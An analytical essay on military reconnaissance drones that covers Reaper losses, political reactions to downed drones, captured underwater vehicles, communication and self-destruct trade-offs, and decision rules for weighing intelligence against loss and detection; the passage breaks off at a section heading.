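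The U.S. Air Force is trying to make losses acceptable by buying a cheaper unmanned aircraft. Such an aircraft is called "attritable", meaning that its owner wants it back but can afford to lose it. *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026) reports a target of $10 million per airframe for the Massed Modular Aircraft, the Reaper's planned successor. That price excludes the sensors a reconnaissance aircraft needs, and an expensive camera may still make the aircraft too valuable to risk freely.

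A lost Reaper is hard to replace. Its maker, General Atomics, has closed the production line and would need two to three years to restart it, according to *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026). i24NEWS reports that when the Air Force looked for spare aircraft, the company had fewer than ten left. A newer version, the MQ-9B, costs roughly $30 million. The Reaper's successor is years away. The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028* gives a goal of 100 aircraft by 2029 and 500 by 2032, if Congress provides the money.

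Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* reports that 135 aircraft remain, against a stated requirement of 189. The pre-war fleet of about 165 was already below that requirement, if the two figures count the same aircraft. Stassis reports that the inventory has more than halved since the 2022 fiscal year, so over 100 Reapers had left the fleet before the war began. Task & Purpose counts only seven shot down by the Houthis in Yemen in 2025 and 12 lost in accidents since 2021, so the Air Force probably retired most of the rest before the war made Reapers even scarcer.

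Wilsbach called the Reaper "perhaps the most valuable player" of the campaign. In this view, 45 aircraft were a tolerable loss for work that would otherwise have put crews over Iran. Another view is that the United States used up a fleet it couldn't replace. Tabor told senators he was concerned, and a Pentagon budget request, as relayed by the Russian agency Novy Den, describes a dangerous shortage that puts more strain on the remaining aircraft.

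Cantwell would much rather lose Reapers than crews, but he still calls the losses "a big deal" because no other aircraft is ready to take over the Reaper's work and there was no plan to replace the ones shot down. Sending a Reaper instead of a crewed aircraft protects a crew today but can leave fewer Reapers for next year. The public counts lack the figures needed to judge whether the whole exchange was worthwhile, especially how many sorties the Reapers flew and how many of those a crewed aircraft would otherwise have had to fly.

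### Whether a lost drone is politically cheap

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested the political premise with an experiment. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a U.S. military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and Dakastan. Katunia had shot down a U.S. reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a U.S. ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

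All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, shows of force or flying further from the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Only one drone team would have tried to recover the wreckage, and only if it was easy.

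Only seven teams took part, but all three that recommended strikes were in the crewed group. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes whichever type of aircraft was lost, random assignment would have put them all in that group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 U.S. military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived. The games couldn't test that case because everyone aboard had died.

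The players were advising a commander, and elected leaders may weigh public opinion more heavily than they did. The players faced no live opponent or real consequences. They were also judging an old, cheap drone, which one player called "a mostly disposable asset".

An incident in 2019 suggests that states can show restraint even after losing an expensive drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) recounts how Iran shot down a U.S. Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. Lin-Greenberg gives its price as $130 million. Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. Nobody can know how he would have responded if a crew had died. Two incidents between Turkey and Russia allow a closer comparison. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When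 Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. The crew was probably not the only difference between the two incidents.

The Reaper losses add little to this evidence, because the United States and Iran were already fighting. They do fit a limit Lin-Greenberg sets on his finding. He expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses seriously reduce a state's ability to operate, and expects states with small fleets to reach that point sooner. Losing drones may therefore also have political consequences for a government that can't replace them.

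Restraint also makes shooting down a drone more attractive to an adversary if it leads them to expect no serious retaliation. Lin-Greenberg reports a further wargame that supports this. The chance of loss per sortie therefore depends partly on how the owner responded to the last loss. If a mild response raised that chance from 2% to 4%, the share of vehicles surviving 50 sorties would fall from 36% to 13%.

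## Secrecy, and what it costs the operator

The owner of a reconnaissance vehicle may want to hide four things: that it is there, whose it is, what it is looking for, and how it works. An adversary can discover one of these without discovering the rest, and some discoveries do more lasting harm than others. If launch crews learn that an aircraft is overhead one night, they may hide their launchers until morning. If they learn how its sensor works, they may be able to hide from every aircraft that carries the same sensor.

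### Four secrets that come apart

A vehicle can remain secret until somebody catches it. TWZ's *Chinese Underwater Sea Glider Drone Caught By Fisherman In The Philippines* describes an underwater glider found on 30 December 2024, about six miles off the island province of Masbate. Such gliders travel slowly by rising and sinking through the water. Apparently nobody had noticed this one operating before it was caught.

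Recovering a vehicle may not establish who owns it. Police suspected that the Masbate glider was Chinese, according to CBS News' *Suspected Chinese underwater spy drone found by fishermen*. By May 2025, people had found at least six underwater drones in Philippine waters. GMA News' *Suspected underwater drone recovered off Pangasinan waters* (2025) quotes a navy spokesperson who put the likelihood that China had deployed some of them at "55 to 80%". In April 2026, an Indonesian fisherman pulled a vehicle out of the Lombok Strait. Militarnyi's *Indonesian Fisherman Catches Chinese Underwater Drone in Key Shipping Strait* names a Chinese shipbuilding corporation as its developer, but confirming that wouldn't show who launched it. The Indonesian navy was still investigating the vehicle's origin, according to SOFX's *Indonesian Fisherman Recovers Chinese UUV in Lombok Strait* (2026).

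Even when a vehicle's owner is known, it can be unclear whether a government is responsible for what it does. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised* (2026) discusses a small unmanned boat that photographed a Chinese warship at close range in June 2026. The boat belonged to a private company, Seasats, which released the footage. China could easily learn who owned the boat, but it couldn't tell from that whether to treat the encounter as the act of a government.

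An operator can hide what a vehicle is looking for even when the vehicle's presence and owner are public. Public tracking data showed the path of the Triton that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, but not what its sensors were recording. Taking a vehicle apart may not reveal its purpose either. The Maritime Executive's *Fishermen Find Suspected Chinese Spy Drone in Central Philippines* explains that gliders measure temperature and salinity, which oceanographers want for research and navies need for hiding submarines from sonar.

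How a vehicle works may stay secret longer than anything else about it. In September 2026, Iran displayed a Dive-LD, a U.S. underwater vehicle it had captured near Hormuz. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought Iranian engineers could copy its mechanical systems but was more doubtful that they could get into its software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*.

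### Drones that people on the ground can hear

The soldiers whom Bakdash and colleagues interviewed called a few types of unmanned aircraft "flying lawnmowers" because they made a distinct buzz that people on the ground could often hear. The operators were sometimes unaware of it, because the noise that reaches the ground varies with altitude, terrain and weather. A crew watching through a camera from another continent has no direct way to notice the noise, and may believe it is observing in secret when the people on screen can hear the aircraft.

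Besides harming the mission, the noise could draw attention to soldiers nearby. But the soldiers also described cases in which they wanted people to hear the aircraft. They compared these flights to a "presence patrol", in which troops move through an area to be seen.

Hiding the aircraft's presence isn't always a goal. An audible patrol can still conceal where its camera is pointing and how much it can see, and it may deter more people if they have to guess. But people who know they are being watched may change what they do. If the crews on the headland hear a loud aircraft, they might leave their launchers under netting all night. That would suit a commander whose ships are about to sail past, but the patrol would have failed if its purpose was to find out whether there were any launchers.

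Whether the aircraft should be heard therefore depends on the mission's purpose, and the operator can decide only if they know roughly how far the sound carries. Bakdash and colleagues suggest adding a model of each aircraft's noise to the software crews use for planning and flying. For the headland, such a model might show that a route behind a ridge would keep the noise away from the launcher crews.

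### Why a hidden vehicle is hard to supervise

When a vehicle transmits video and position reports, encryption protects their content and may conceal what the vehicle is looking for. But an adversary who can't read the signal may still detect it and work out roughly where it came from. The transmissions that let the operator follow the mission can therefore also reveal it to the adversary.

Radio hardly works under water, so a vehicle has to raise an antenna or release a buoy to communicate. Flakus sets out three options for the Orca. If it neither sends nor receives during the mission, the commander can't change its task. If it raises an antenna that only receives, the commander can send new orders but won't know whether they arrived, and the broadcast might reveal the general area of operations. If it releases a two-way buoy, the commander can send orders and get confirmation, but the reply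 would probably reveal the vehicle's position.

The frequency of contact matters as well as its direction. The table compares three arrangements.

| | Continuous link | Short scheduled reports | Silence until return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator knows | Position, faults, detected threats and the sensor picture | Position, faults and perhaps a few findings, as they stood at the last report | The plan |
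| Age of that knowledge | Seconds | Up to the full interval between reports | The whole time since launch |
| Decisions to make before launch | What the vehicle does if the link fails | The same, plus when to report, what justifies an early report and how to treat a missed one | Every response to a threat, fault or discovery, and when to give up and return |
| Radio signals an adversary could detect | Constant | Brief | None |

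An operator with a continuous link can turn the vehicle away when a patrol boat approaches, but one who relies on scheduled reports may learn about the boat hours later, after the vehicle's software has reacted or failed to. Army Recognition's *DSEI 2025 U.S. Anduril New Dive-XL Unmanned Submarine* (2025) describes the trade-off for long undersea missions as one of "bandwidth and command authority", since the software makes its own decisions between updates.

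Suppose an underwater vehicle travels at 3 knots and reports every 12 hours. If it goes off its route just after a report, it could be anywhere within 36 nautical miles of its last reported position when the next one is due, an area of about 4,000 square nautical miles. Reporting every six hours would cut the area to about 1,000 square nautical miles, but it would double the number of transmissions.

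A missed report is also hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing the vehicle between one report and the next, and that a report from a sound vehicle fails to get through 5% of the time. After one missed report, the chance that the vehicle is lost is only about 17%. After two in a row, it is about 81%. Waiting for the second report makes the operator much surer, but it takes another 12 hours, in which a stranded vehicle may drift towards another country's coast. The 81% figure assumes that the two failures are independent, but a broken antenna or a long storm could block both reports from a vehicle that is otherwise fine.

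Keeping the vehicle silent until it returns removes the radio signals but leaves the operator with nothing to interpret until then. This works when the information can wait, but not when a commander has to decide tonight whether to send ships past the headland. Flakus expects the Orca mostly to collect general information about an area, partly because the voyage home and the analysis take so long.

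An adversary is less likely to find and attack a silent vehicle, but if the vehicle develops a fault, its operator has no chance to manage it. Where breakdowns cause more losses than enemy action, a vehicle may be safer if it reports occasionally.

### What captured vehicles gave away

Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a U.S. stealth reconnaissance aircraft, in 2011. President Obama publicly asked for it back (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*), and his request confirmed that the aircraft was American. Iran later claimed to have reverse-engineered it and showed new models that seemed to follow its design. It is unclear how much Iran learned, because engineers can copy an aircraft's outline from photographs. The resemblance doesn't show that they reproduced its sensors or the materials that make it hard to detect.

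The underwater glider that China took in December 2016 held fewer secrets. A U.S. Navy ship had deployed it in international waters, according to Pentagon officials quoted in Michigan Public's *China Seizes U.S. Underwater Drone From International Waters, Pentagon Says* (2016). White and Roskar, in *So China Grabbed Our Ocean Drone Does It Really Matter*, say that Teledyne made and sold gliders of this type commercially. They call the gliders purely scientific instruments, not "spy" equipment. White is a retired rear admiral, and both wrote for an organisation that promotes ocean science.

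They are persuasive about the hardware, since seizing a machine that is already on sale reveals little about it. Their description of its purpose is less convincing, because a navy can use the same measurements to hide its submarines. The glider's route could have suggested which waters the U.S. Navy wanted to understand, even if nothing inside it was secret.

The Dive-LD case of September 2026 is harder to judge because both sides had reasons to distort what happened. Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced on 8 September that they had "trapped" one of the most modern U.S. unmanned submarines. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the region. The spokesperson called it an older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone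 in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Reuters couldn't verify Iran's claims. *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), on the website of Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, claimed that the capture could expose navigation data and seabed intelligence.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the vehicle's maker, Anduril, also played down the loss. Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* quotes him as saying that the vehicle had worked in the region for months and thousands of hours, and that its designers had treated capture as "an expected possibility". He also said it had provided significant value, which is consistent with the Pentagon's account if the data was useful but not sensitive, or if the operators had already removed the data. But if the vehicle still held records of where it had been over those months, they could show Iran which parts of the seabed interested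 the United States.

*IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that PressTV published close-up footage and that outsiders could recognise the model from its shape and the block letters on its hull, so the owner was easy to establish. A Dive-LD costs about $2.5 million, a small fraction of the price of a Reaper, so the financial loss was modest. Iran's most certain gain was publicity, and its embassies spent days mocking the United States online.

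In its statement, the Pentagon didn't explain when the operators noticed the malfunction or whether anyone tried to reach the vehicle before Iran did. A quick response can recover a seized vehicle, as it did in August 2022, when an Iranian ship took a U.S. Saildrone, an unmanned surface vessel, in tow. The U.S. Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the Saildrone, according to Outlook India's *Iran Captures US Underwater Drone, Likely To Reverse Engineer It*. Several days later, an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day. The owner of a silent underwater vehicle may first learn of its capture from the captor, whereas a surface vessel can keep reporting its position while it is being towed away.

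### Who should destroy a stranded vehicle

When a Reaper came down on 31 August 2025, the aims of preserving the aircraft and maintaining secrecy conflicted within a few minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reports that the engine failed at the end of a 19-hour mission, at an undisclosed location in U.S. Central Command's region. Two automatic attempts to restart it failed, as did two by the crew in South Dakota. A liaison officer then told them to make a soft landing to preserve the aircraft. They looked for flat desert and changed the site a few times to avoid populated areas. They lost the link below 2,000 feet, so even this continuously supervised aircraft was out of contact when it touched down and its landing gear collapsed.

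U.S. forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest on site. A soft landing makes sense if someone can recover the aircraft. Otherwise, it may leave more for an adversary to study, although it can also make the sensitive parts easier to remove.

Crashing an aircraft on purpose may not protect its secrets. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an Ohio Air National Guard crew who couldn't restart their aircraft's engine and deliberately flew it into an empty mountainside. The aircraft and a missile survived mostly intact, so an Army team had to go to the site, remove the sensitive components and destroy the rest.

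Destruction also deprives the owner of evidence. The investigators of the 2025 crash had no wreckage to examine, but they had the aircraft's data logs. The manufacturer reproduced the logged change in fuel flow in its laboratory by suddenly closing a valve, and the board concluded that a chafed wire had probably cut off the fuel. Another Reaper crashed in the mountains in December 2014, and nobody recovered the wreckage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Failed Starter-Generator Caused Reaper Crash* reports that the exact cause of its electrical failure remained unclear. If a vehicle transmits nothing until it returns, its only log may be on board, and destroying the vehicle would destroy the log.

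It isn't public who ordered the 2025 demolition. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, notes that the report gives no details of the demolition and that U.S. forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep them from an enemy. Even the order to land softly is slightly unclear, because the report uses "directed", "advised" and "instructed" for the same message. If it was advice, the pilot was free to crash the aircraft instead, and a crew with under ten minutes of gliding left shouldn't have to work out whether a message is advice or an order.

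The commander, or someone the commander has named, is usually the best person to order a vehicle's destruction. The crew knows the vehicle's condition but may not know whether a recovery team is close enough, how the local government would react to an explosion, or how many other missions depend on the same sensor. When an adversary is minutes away from the vehicle, there is a case for letting the operator decide, but the commander can grant that authority before take-off. As long as the link works, the vehicle's software doesn't have to make the decision in either case.

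Without a link, the only alternatives are to programme the decision in advance or to accept that the vehicle may be captured. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in Iraq, an electrical failure cut off all communication with a Predator drone, and its software automatically shut down the engine. The $4.5 million aircraft went into a spin and broke up on impact. That may have been the right design, since an aircraft that nobody can control is a danger to others. But the software was responding to a fault, and would have destroyed the aircraft whether or not an adversary was near.

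Loss of contact is a poor trigger for destroying a vehicle to keep its secrets. An underwater vehicle might report every 12 hours and fail to get through 5% of the time for harmless reasons. If it destroyed itself after a single failure, it would have about a 64% chance of doing so within ten days with nothing else wrong. If it waited for two failures in a row, the chance would still be about 4%, assuming the failures were independent.

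Mistakenly destroying a vehicle would do more harm on a silent mission. An aircraft with a continuous link has already sent home much of what it collected, so destroying it mainly means losing the airframe and sensors. A vehicle that has been silent for weeks still carries all the intelligence it has collected. People may also be nearby. Fishermen found the vehicles off Masbate and in the Lombok Strait, and an explosive charge triggered by handling could have killed them. Investigators found no explosives in the Lombok vehicle.

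Erasing the stored data would be safer for whoever finds the vehicle, but a false alarm would still destroy the intelligence. The owner can also limit the damage by leaving secret equipment off any vehicle that an adversary may capture, as the Pentagon says it did with the Dive-LD. This does more to protect how the vehicle works than what it was looking for. The recordings may be the most sensitive thing on board, and a vehicle that doesn't transmit has to carry all of them home.

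## How the three goals can be weighed against each other

Even a planner who knew exactly how likely the aircraft was to get the needed information, be lost or be detected on each route past the headland would still need a rule for choosing a route. Common rules are a weighted sum, a hard limit on risk, a strict order of priority, or a set of options from which a person picks. Each rule requires different input from the commander, and different rules can lead to different routes from the same estimates.

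Here is an invented example with three routes past the headland:

| Route | Chance of identifying the launchers | Chance of losing the aircraft | Chance that the adversary detects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far | 40% | 1% | 5% |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| Close | 90% | 20% | 50% |

### Four rules for choosing a route

A weighted sum puts all three goals on one scale. If an identification is worth 10 points, the score of a route is:

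score = 10 × chance of identification − cost of loss × chance of loss − cost of detection × chance of detection

With a loss costing 20 points and detection costing 4, the middle route scores 7 − 1 − 0.8 = 5.2, which is the highest of the three. Other costs lead to other choices:

| Cost of loss | Cost of detection | Far | Middle | Close | Route chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 | Middle |
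| 5 | 1 | 3.9 | 6.55 | 7.5 | Close |
| 20 | 20 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −5.0 | Far |

Penalties of 5 and 1 might suit a cheap aircraft and an urgent question, while 20 and 20 might suit a flight that the adversary must not learn about. To use this rule, the commander has to state how much each outcome matters relative to the others, for example that losing the aircraft is twice as bad as identifying the launchers is good.

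To set a hard limit, the commander only has to name a ceiling. If no route may carry more than a 3% chance of loss, only the far route is left, whatever the weights. The "risk envelope" in British orders can work like this. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a survey, describes a version called the ε-constraint method, which gives each goal its own limit and assumes complete knowledge of the environment. That assumption matters because a small error in an estimate can change which routes are allowed. A 5% ceiling allows the middle route but would exclude it if the staff estimated its risk at 5.1%, and estimates are rarely that accurate. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs in Contested Environments* (2025) criticises a range of earlier route planners for assuming perfect knowledge of the adversary's radars.

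People also treat the same limit differently on different missions. *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* reports an experiment in which 16 people planned drone routes that could not meet every requirement. The type of mission had the largest effect on which requirements they relaxed. In search and rescue, they tried to get supplies to as many people as possible, even if that meant sacrificing vehicles.

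Under a strict order of priority, the commander ranks the goals and needs no numbers. Putting identification first selects the close route, and putting either preservation or secrecy first selects the far one. The middle route is never chosen because it isn't the best on any goal. Lower goals only break ties, so a planner that puts identification first would choose the close route over one with an 89% chance of identification and a 2% chance of loss. Adding a threshold makes the rule less extreme. For example, requiring at least a 60% chance of identification and then choosing the lowest risk of loss selects the middle route.

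Software sometimes uses weights to approximate a strict order of priority. *Marine Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Scheduling to Maximise Scientific Impact* (2026) ranks five goals, starting with the number of scientific tasks its vehicles carry out, and then combines them in a weighted sum. The sum preserves the ranking only if the top goal's weight is so large that no gain on the lower goals can make up for a loss on the top one.

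The remaining rule is to remove every route that another route beats and let a person choose from the rest, called the *Pareto set*. One route beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. All three routes stay in the set. A fourth route with a 60% chance of identification, a 6% chance of loss and a 25% chance of detection would be removed, because the middle route is better on all three goals. *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (2024) justifies keeping a set on the grounds that no single path is best when there are several goals.

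With a Pareto set, the commander doesn't have to state any preference beforehand, but somebody has to weigh the goals afterwards to choose a route, which is harder when there are more routes and less time. The method suits design work, where there is more time. *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026) uses Pareto sets to compare camera angles and numbers of aircraft by how accurately they locate two kinds of target at sea and what the mission costs.

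A Pareto set can also show that there is no trade-off to make. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) tested robots in simulated sea rescues, where the goals were to rescue swimmers and avoid collisions. By 200 seconds into the mission, one setting of the simpler baseline behaviours beat all the others on both goals. Robots with evolved behaviours did better on both, but their greater skill created a trade-off, because they could rescue more swimmers only by risking more collisions.

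Weighted sums can miss members of the Pareto set. Suppose a route with a bend in it offers a 75% chance of identification, a 12% chance of loss and a 35% chance of detection. No other route beats it on every goal, and a commander who needs at least 75% identification and can accept at most 15% loss would have to choose it. But no set of weights will select it, because under any weights either the middle or the close route scores higher. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), on scheduling drones that carry computing equipment, makes the same criticism of reducing several goals to one objective.

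### A planner that weighs information against survival

Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, apply a weighted sum to a robot that maps hazards which can destroy it. The map is a grid, and for each cell the robot holds a probability *q* that the cell contains a hazard. The planner measures its uncertainty about a cell by Shannon entropy:

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

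Entropy is zero when the robot is certain and highest when the probability is 50%. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, it is 0.69 at 50% and 0.33 at 10%. The planner adds up the entropy of all the cells to get the uncertainty of the whole map.

The *expected information gain* of a path is the average amount by which the robot's observations along it would reduce that total. The simulated sensor reports a hazard 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. Observing a cell with a 10% chance of a hazard therefore reduces the total by about 0.18 nats on average, and observing one with a 50% chance reduces it by about 0.43 nats. The robot has to enter a cell to observe it, so the most informative cells can also be very dangerous.

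The danger of a path depends on the *lethality* ℓ of each hazard, the chance that it destroys a robot that meets it. The probability that hazards end the trip is:

R = 1 − the product of (1 − qℓ) over all cells on the path

With a lethality of 0.7, a cell with a 10% chance of a hazard carries a 7% risk. Crossing five such cells carries a risk of about 30% (1 − 0.93⁵).

Before subtracting this risk from the information, the planner can distort it with a formula that Drazen Prelec published in 1998 to describe how people weigh probabilities:

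w(p) = exp(−β(−log p)^α)

Srivastava and colleagues keep β at 1. When α is also 1, the formula leaves every probability unchanged. Below 1 it inflates small probabilities, and above 1 it shrinks them. This is what it does to the loss chances of the three invented routes:

| Route | True chance of loss | Weighted, α = 0.5 | Weighted, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far | 1% | 12% | under 0.01% |
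| Middle | 5% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Close | 20% | 28% | 13% |

The distortion affects only how the planner ranks paths. The robot still updates its map by ordinary probability theory, and the simulated hazards destroy it at their true rate. The planner chooses the path with the highest value of:

J = B − η × w(R)

Here B is the information gain, with the entropy calculated from probabilities distorted in the same way, and η (eta) is the weight on risk. When α is 1, B is the ordinary information gain and the formula is a plain weighted sum.

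If one path offers more information than another but also more risk, there is a value of η at which the planner is indifferent between them:

η* = difference in B ÷ difference in w(R)

The planner takes the more informative path when η is below this *switching boundary* and the safer one when η is above it. The invented routes show how the boundary moves with α. This example ignores detection and uses 10 points per identification in place of B. With undistorted risks, the planner switches from the close route to the middle one at an η of about 13 (2 ÷ 0.15), and from the middle to the far one at 75 (3 ÷ 0.04). With α at 0.5, it switches at about 19 and 50.

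Inflating small risks makes this planner switch to the far route sooner but leave the close one later, because the formula widens the gap between 1% and 5% and narrows the gap between 5% and 20%. Srivastava and colleagues describe values of α below 1 as conservative, which is right for rare hazards, but they also show that the boundary doesn't always move in the same direction as α changes. A commander who wants more caution would get a more predictable result by raising η.

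### What the simulation found

To isolate the effect of the ranking rule, Srivastava and colleagues changed only the formula for J and kept the sensor, map updates, available paths and search method the same. Each run consisted of 40 deployments on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. If a hazard or a mechanical fault stopped the robot, it observed nothing further on that path, and the next deployment started from base.

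The main stage used two arrangements of hazards, with 10% of cells hazardous and a lethality of 0.7, and comprised 13,600 runs. These are the averages per run for four of the rules:

| Ranking rule | Uncertainty removed (nats) | Robots lost | Lost to hazards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information only | 41.72 | 21.21 | 14.62 |
| Information minus a plain risk penalty (η = 2) | 38.90 | 16.22 | 8.00 |
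| Prelec-weighted penalty (α = 0.8, η = 2) | 18.46 | 11.81 | 3.15 |
| Information with a 35% limit on risk | 8.18 | 9.96 | 1.27 |

With the plain penalty, the planner lost 24% fewer robots and gathered only 7% less information, partly because surviving robots keep observing. In one run illustrated in the paper, the information-only planner chose a path with eight planned observations and lost the robot after one, while the Prelec-weighted planner took a safer path and made all eight.

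The 35% limit nearly stopped the exploration. If every unexplored cell has a 10% chance of a hazard, a path through six of them has a 35.3% chance of failure, so a robot may enter only five. Robots still suffered mechanical faults on these short trips, and each run lost about ten of them while yielding very little information.

The case for Prelec weighting is weaker. At α = 0.8 it led to 27% fewer losses than the plain penalty but removed less than half as much uncertainty, which may or may not be a good tradeoff. Srivastava and colleagues claim only that it offers further compromises between information and risk, not that it is better in general. A second stage of 36,000 runs, with more varied hazards, gave similar results. The Prelec formula with α = 1 is the same as the plain penalty, yet the two averaged 14.80 and 15.20 losses in that stage, so differences of that size are probably noise.

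The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether operators would choose these settings or understand them. It also has no secrecy term. The robot can be destroyed, but nobody is looking for it. The hazards are stationary, unlike mobile launchers, and a replacement robot is always available at base, so losing the twentieth robot is treated as no worse than losing the first. The planner gives the same weight to a reduction in uncertainty anywhere on the map, whether or not it would change a commander's decision.

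### A planner that counts secrecy

*The Price of Covertness* (Hu, Jin and Yang, 2026) models a vehicle that has to cross a current and reach its destination by a deadline without giving itself away. The planner combines two of the rules above. It treats the deadline as a hard limit and, among the routes that meet it, picks the one that reveals least.

They measure secrecy by how fast evidence of the vehicle builds up. The defender's sensors produce some false alarms even when nothing is there, at a rate *b*. If the vehicle's presence raises the rate of alarms to *a*, evidence accumulates at a rate of:

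D = a log(a/b) − a + b

Suppose the sensors normally give one false alarm an hour. A vehicle that raises the alarm rate to 1.5 an hour produces about 0.11 units of evidence of its presence each hour, and one that raises it to 2 produces about 0.39. Doubling the number of extra alarms more than triples the evidence, so a short pass close to a sensor can produce more evidence than a long one further away.

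The vehicle also reveals itself when it corrects its course for a current that differs from the forecast. In the model, these corrections add evidence in proportion to the variance of the error in the vehicle's estimate of the current. The vehicle can reduce that error by measuring the water as it travels, and measurements are more informative in some places than in others. It may therefore make a detour early on to learn about the current, because what it learns later can't remove evidence it has already revealed.

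The defender can also plan. It has a fixed amount of sensing to divide among several sites, and Hu and colleagues prove that it loses nothing by putting all of it at one randomly chosen site. The vehicle's planner knows how likely each site is to be chosen, but not which one was.

This model fills the gap that Srivastava and colleagues leave, but it has no term for losing the vehicle, and it assigns value to information about the current, not about the adversary. Anyone combining the two planners would still have to specify how bad detection is compared with losing the vehicle.

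### Three objections to the weighted sum

People find it hard to state weights before seeing which options those weights lead to. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a conversational planning tool, cites a 1997 review by Korhonen and Wallenius in which decision makers made mistakes, returned to options they had rejected, and worked out their preferences as they went.

One reply is that the weights often don't need to be exact. In the invented example, if detection subtracts 4 points, the middle route is best as long as losing the aircraft subtracts between about 5.3 and 60. The commander doesn't have to settle on 20, only to know that losing the aircraft is worse than missing about half an identification and not as bad as missing six. Software could present the question as that comparison.

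Software can also let people react to real options. In *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026), the user looks at a route and names the goal they most want to improve. The software then searches for a route that is better on that goal, without the user ever stating a weight. *ParetoChat* translates ordinary sentences into weights or limits, which is easier for the user but adds the risk of mistranslation. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for spacecraft rendezvous, addresses part of that risk by instructing its language model to leave blank anything the operator hasn't stated. The missing information can then prompt a question, whereas people might not notice an invented weight. Software could also infer weights from an operator's past choices, if those choices are consistent enough.

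The answer to this objection works well for planning on the ground but less well in flight, when an aircraft near a radar may not have time for repeated rounds of looking and adjusting.

Correlation between loss and detection does not by itself make a weighted sum wrong, although another objection to the sum is that it treats the two as separate. They are correlated in the simulated reconnaissance of *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), for example, where the enemy can strike once it has detected the drone. If the close route has a 20% chance of loss, weighted at 20 points, and a 50% chance of detection, weighted at 4, the expected penalty is 6 points whether or not the two tend to happen together.

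The sum is inaccurate when events are more or less harmful together than their separate harms added up. An aircraft that is detected but returns home reveals that someone was looking, and one that crashes in front of the adversary may also reveal how its sensors work. This error can be avoided by assigning a value to each complete outcome, such as "returned undetected", "returned but detected" and "lost where the adversary can recover it", and estimating the chance of each.

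Loss can also be correlated with identification. The example assumes that the aircraft transmits its pictures before it can be lost. If it keeps radio silence and must bring them back, the close route's 90% falls to 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and the middle route's 70% falls to 66.5%, assuming the chances are otherwise independent. At costs of 5 and 1, the close route now scores 5.7 and the middle route 6.2, so the planner switches to the middle route even though the commander's preferences haven't changed.

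A weighted sum is hardest to apply when the commander won't give up a secret for any gain. Suppose an informant inside the launcher unit reported the move to the headland. If an aircraft then flies straight to the right clearing, the adversary may realize that someone informed. Under a weighted sum, a valuable enough picture will always justify exposing the informant, but many commanders would refuse to do that however valuable the picture was.

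Defenders of the method can answer that commanders make this trade-off even when they refuse to quantify it. The far route still has a 5% chance of detection, so if exposure were infinitely bad, no aircraft could fly. A commander who allows that flight has accepted a 5% risk of detection for a 40% chance of identification, and it may be better to say so openly.

That reply is a good answer to the claim that a secret must never be put at risk, but it doesn't show that the informant's life belongs on the same scale as an airframe. The commander may have promised to protect the informant and may see that as a duty rather than one factor among several. Planners can keep such cases out of the weighting. They can forbid any route that makes sense only to someone who had the tip, or look at several other places first so that the flight seems routine, and then use weights to choose among the remaining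 routes. Someone must still have the authority to decide which secrets get this treatment.

### Letting the operator change the objective

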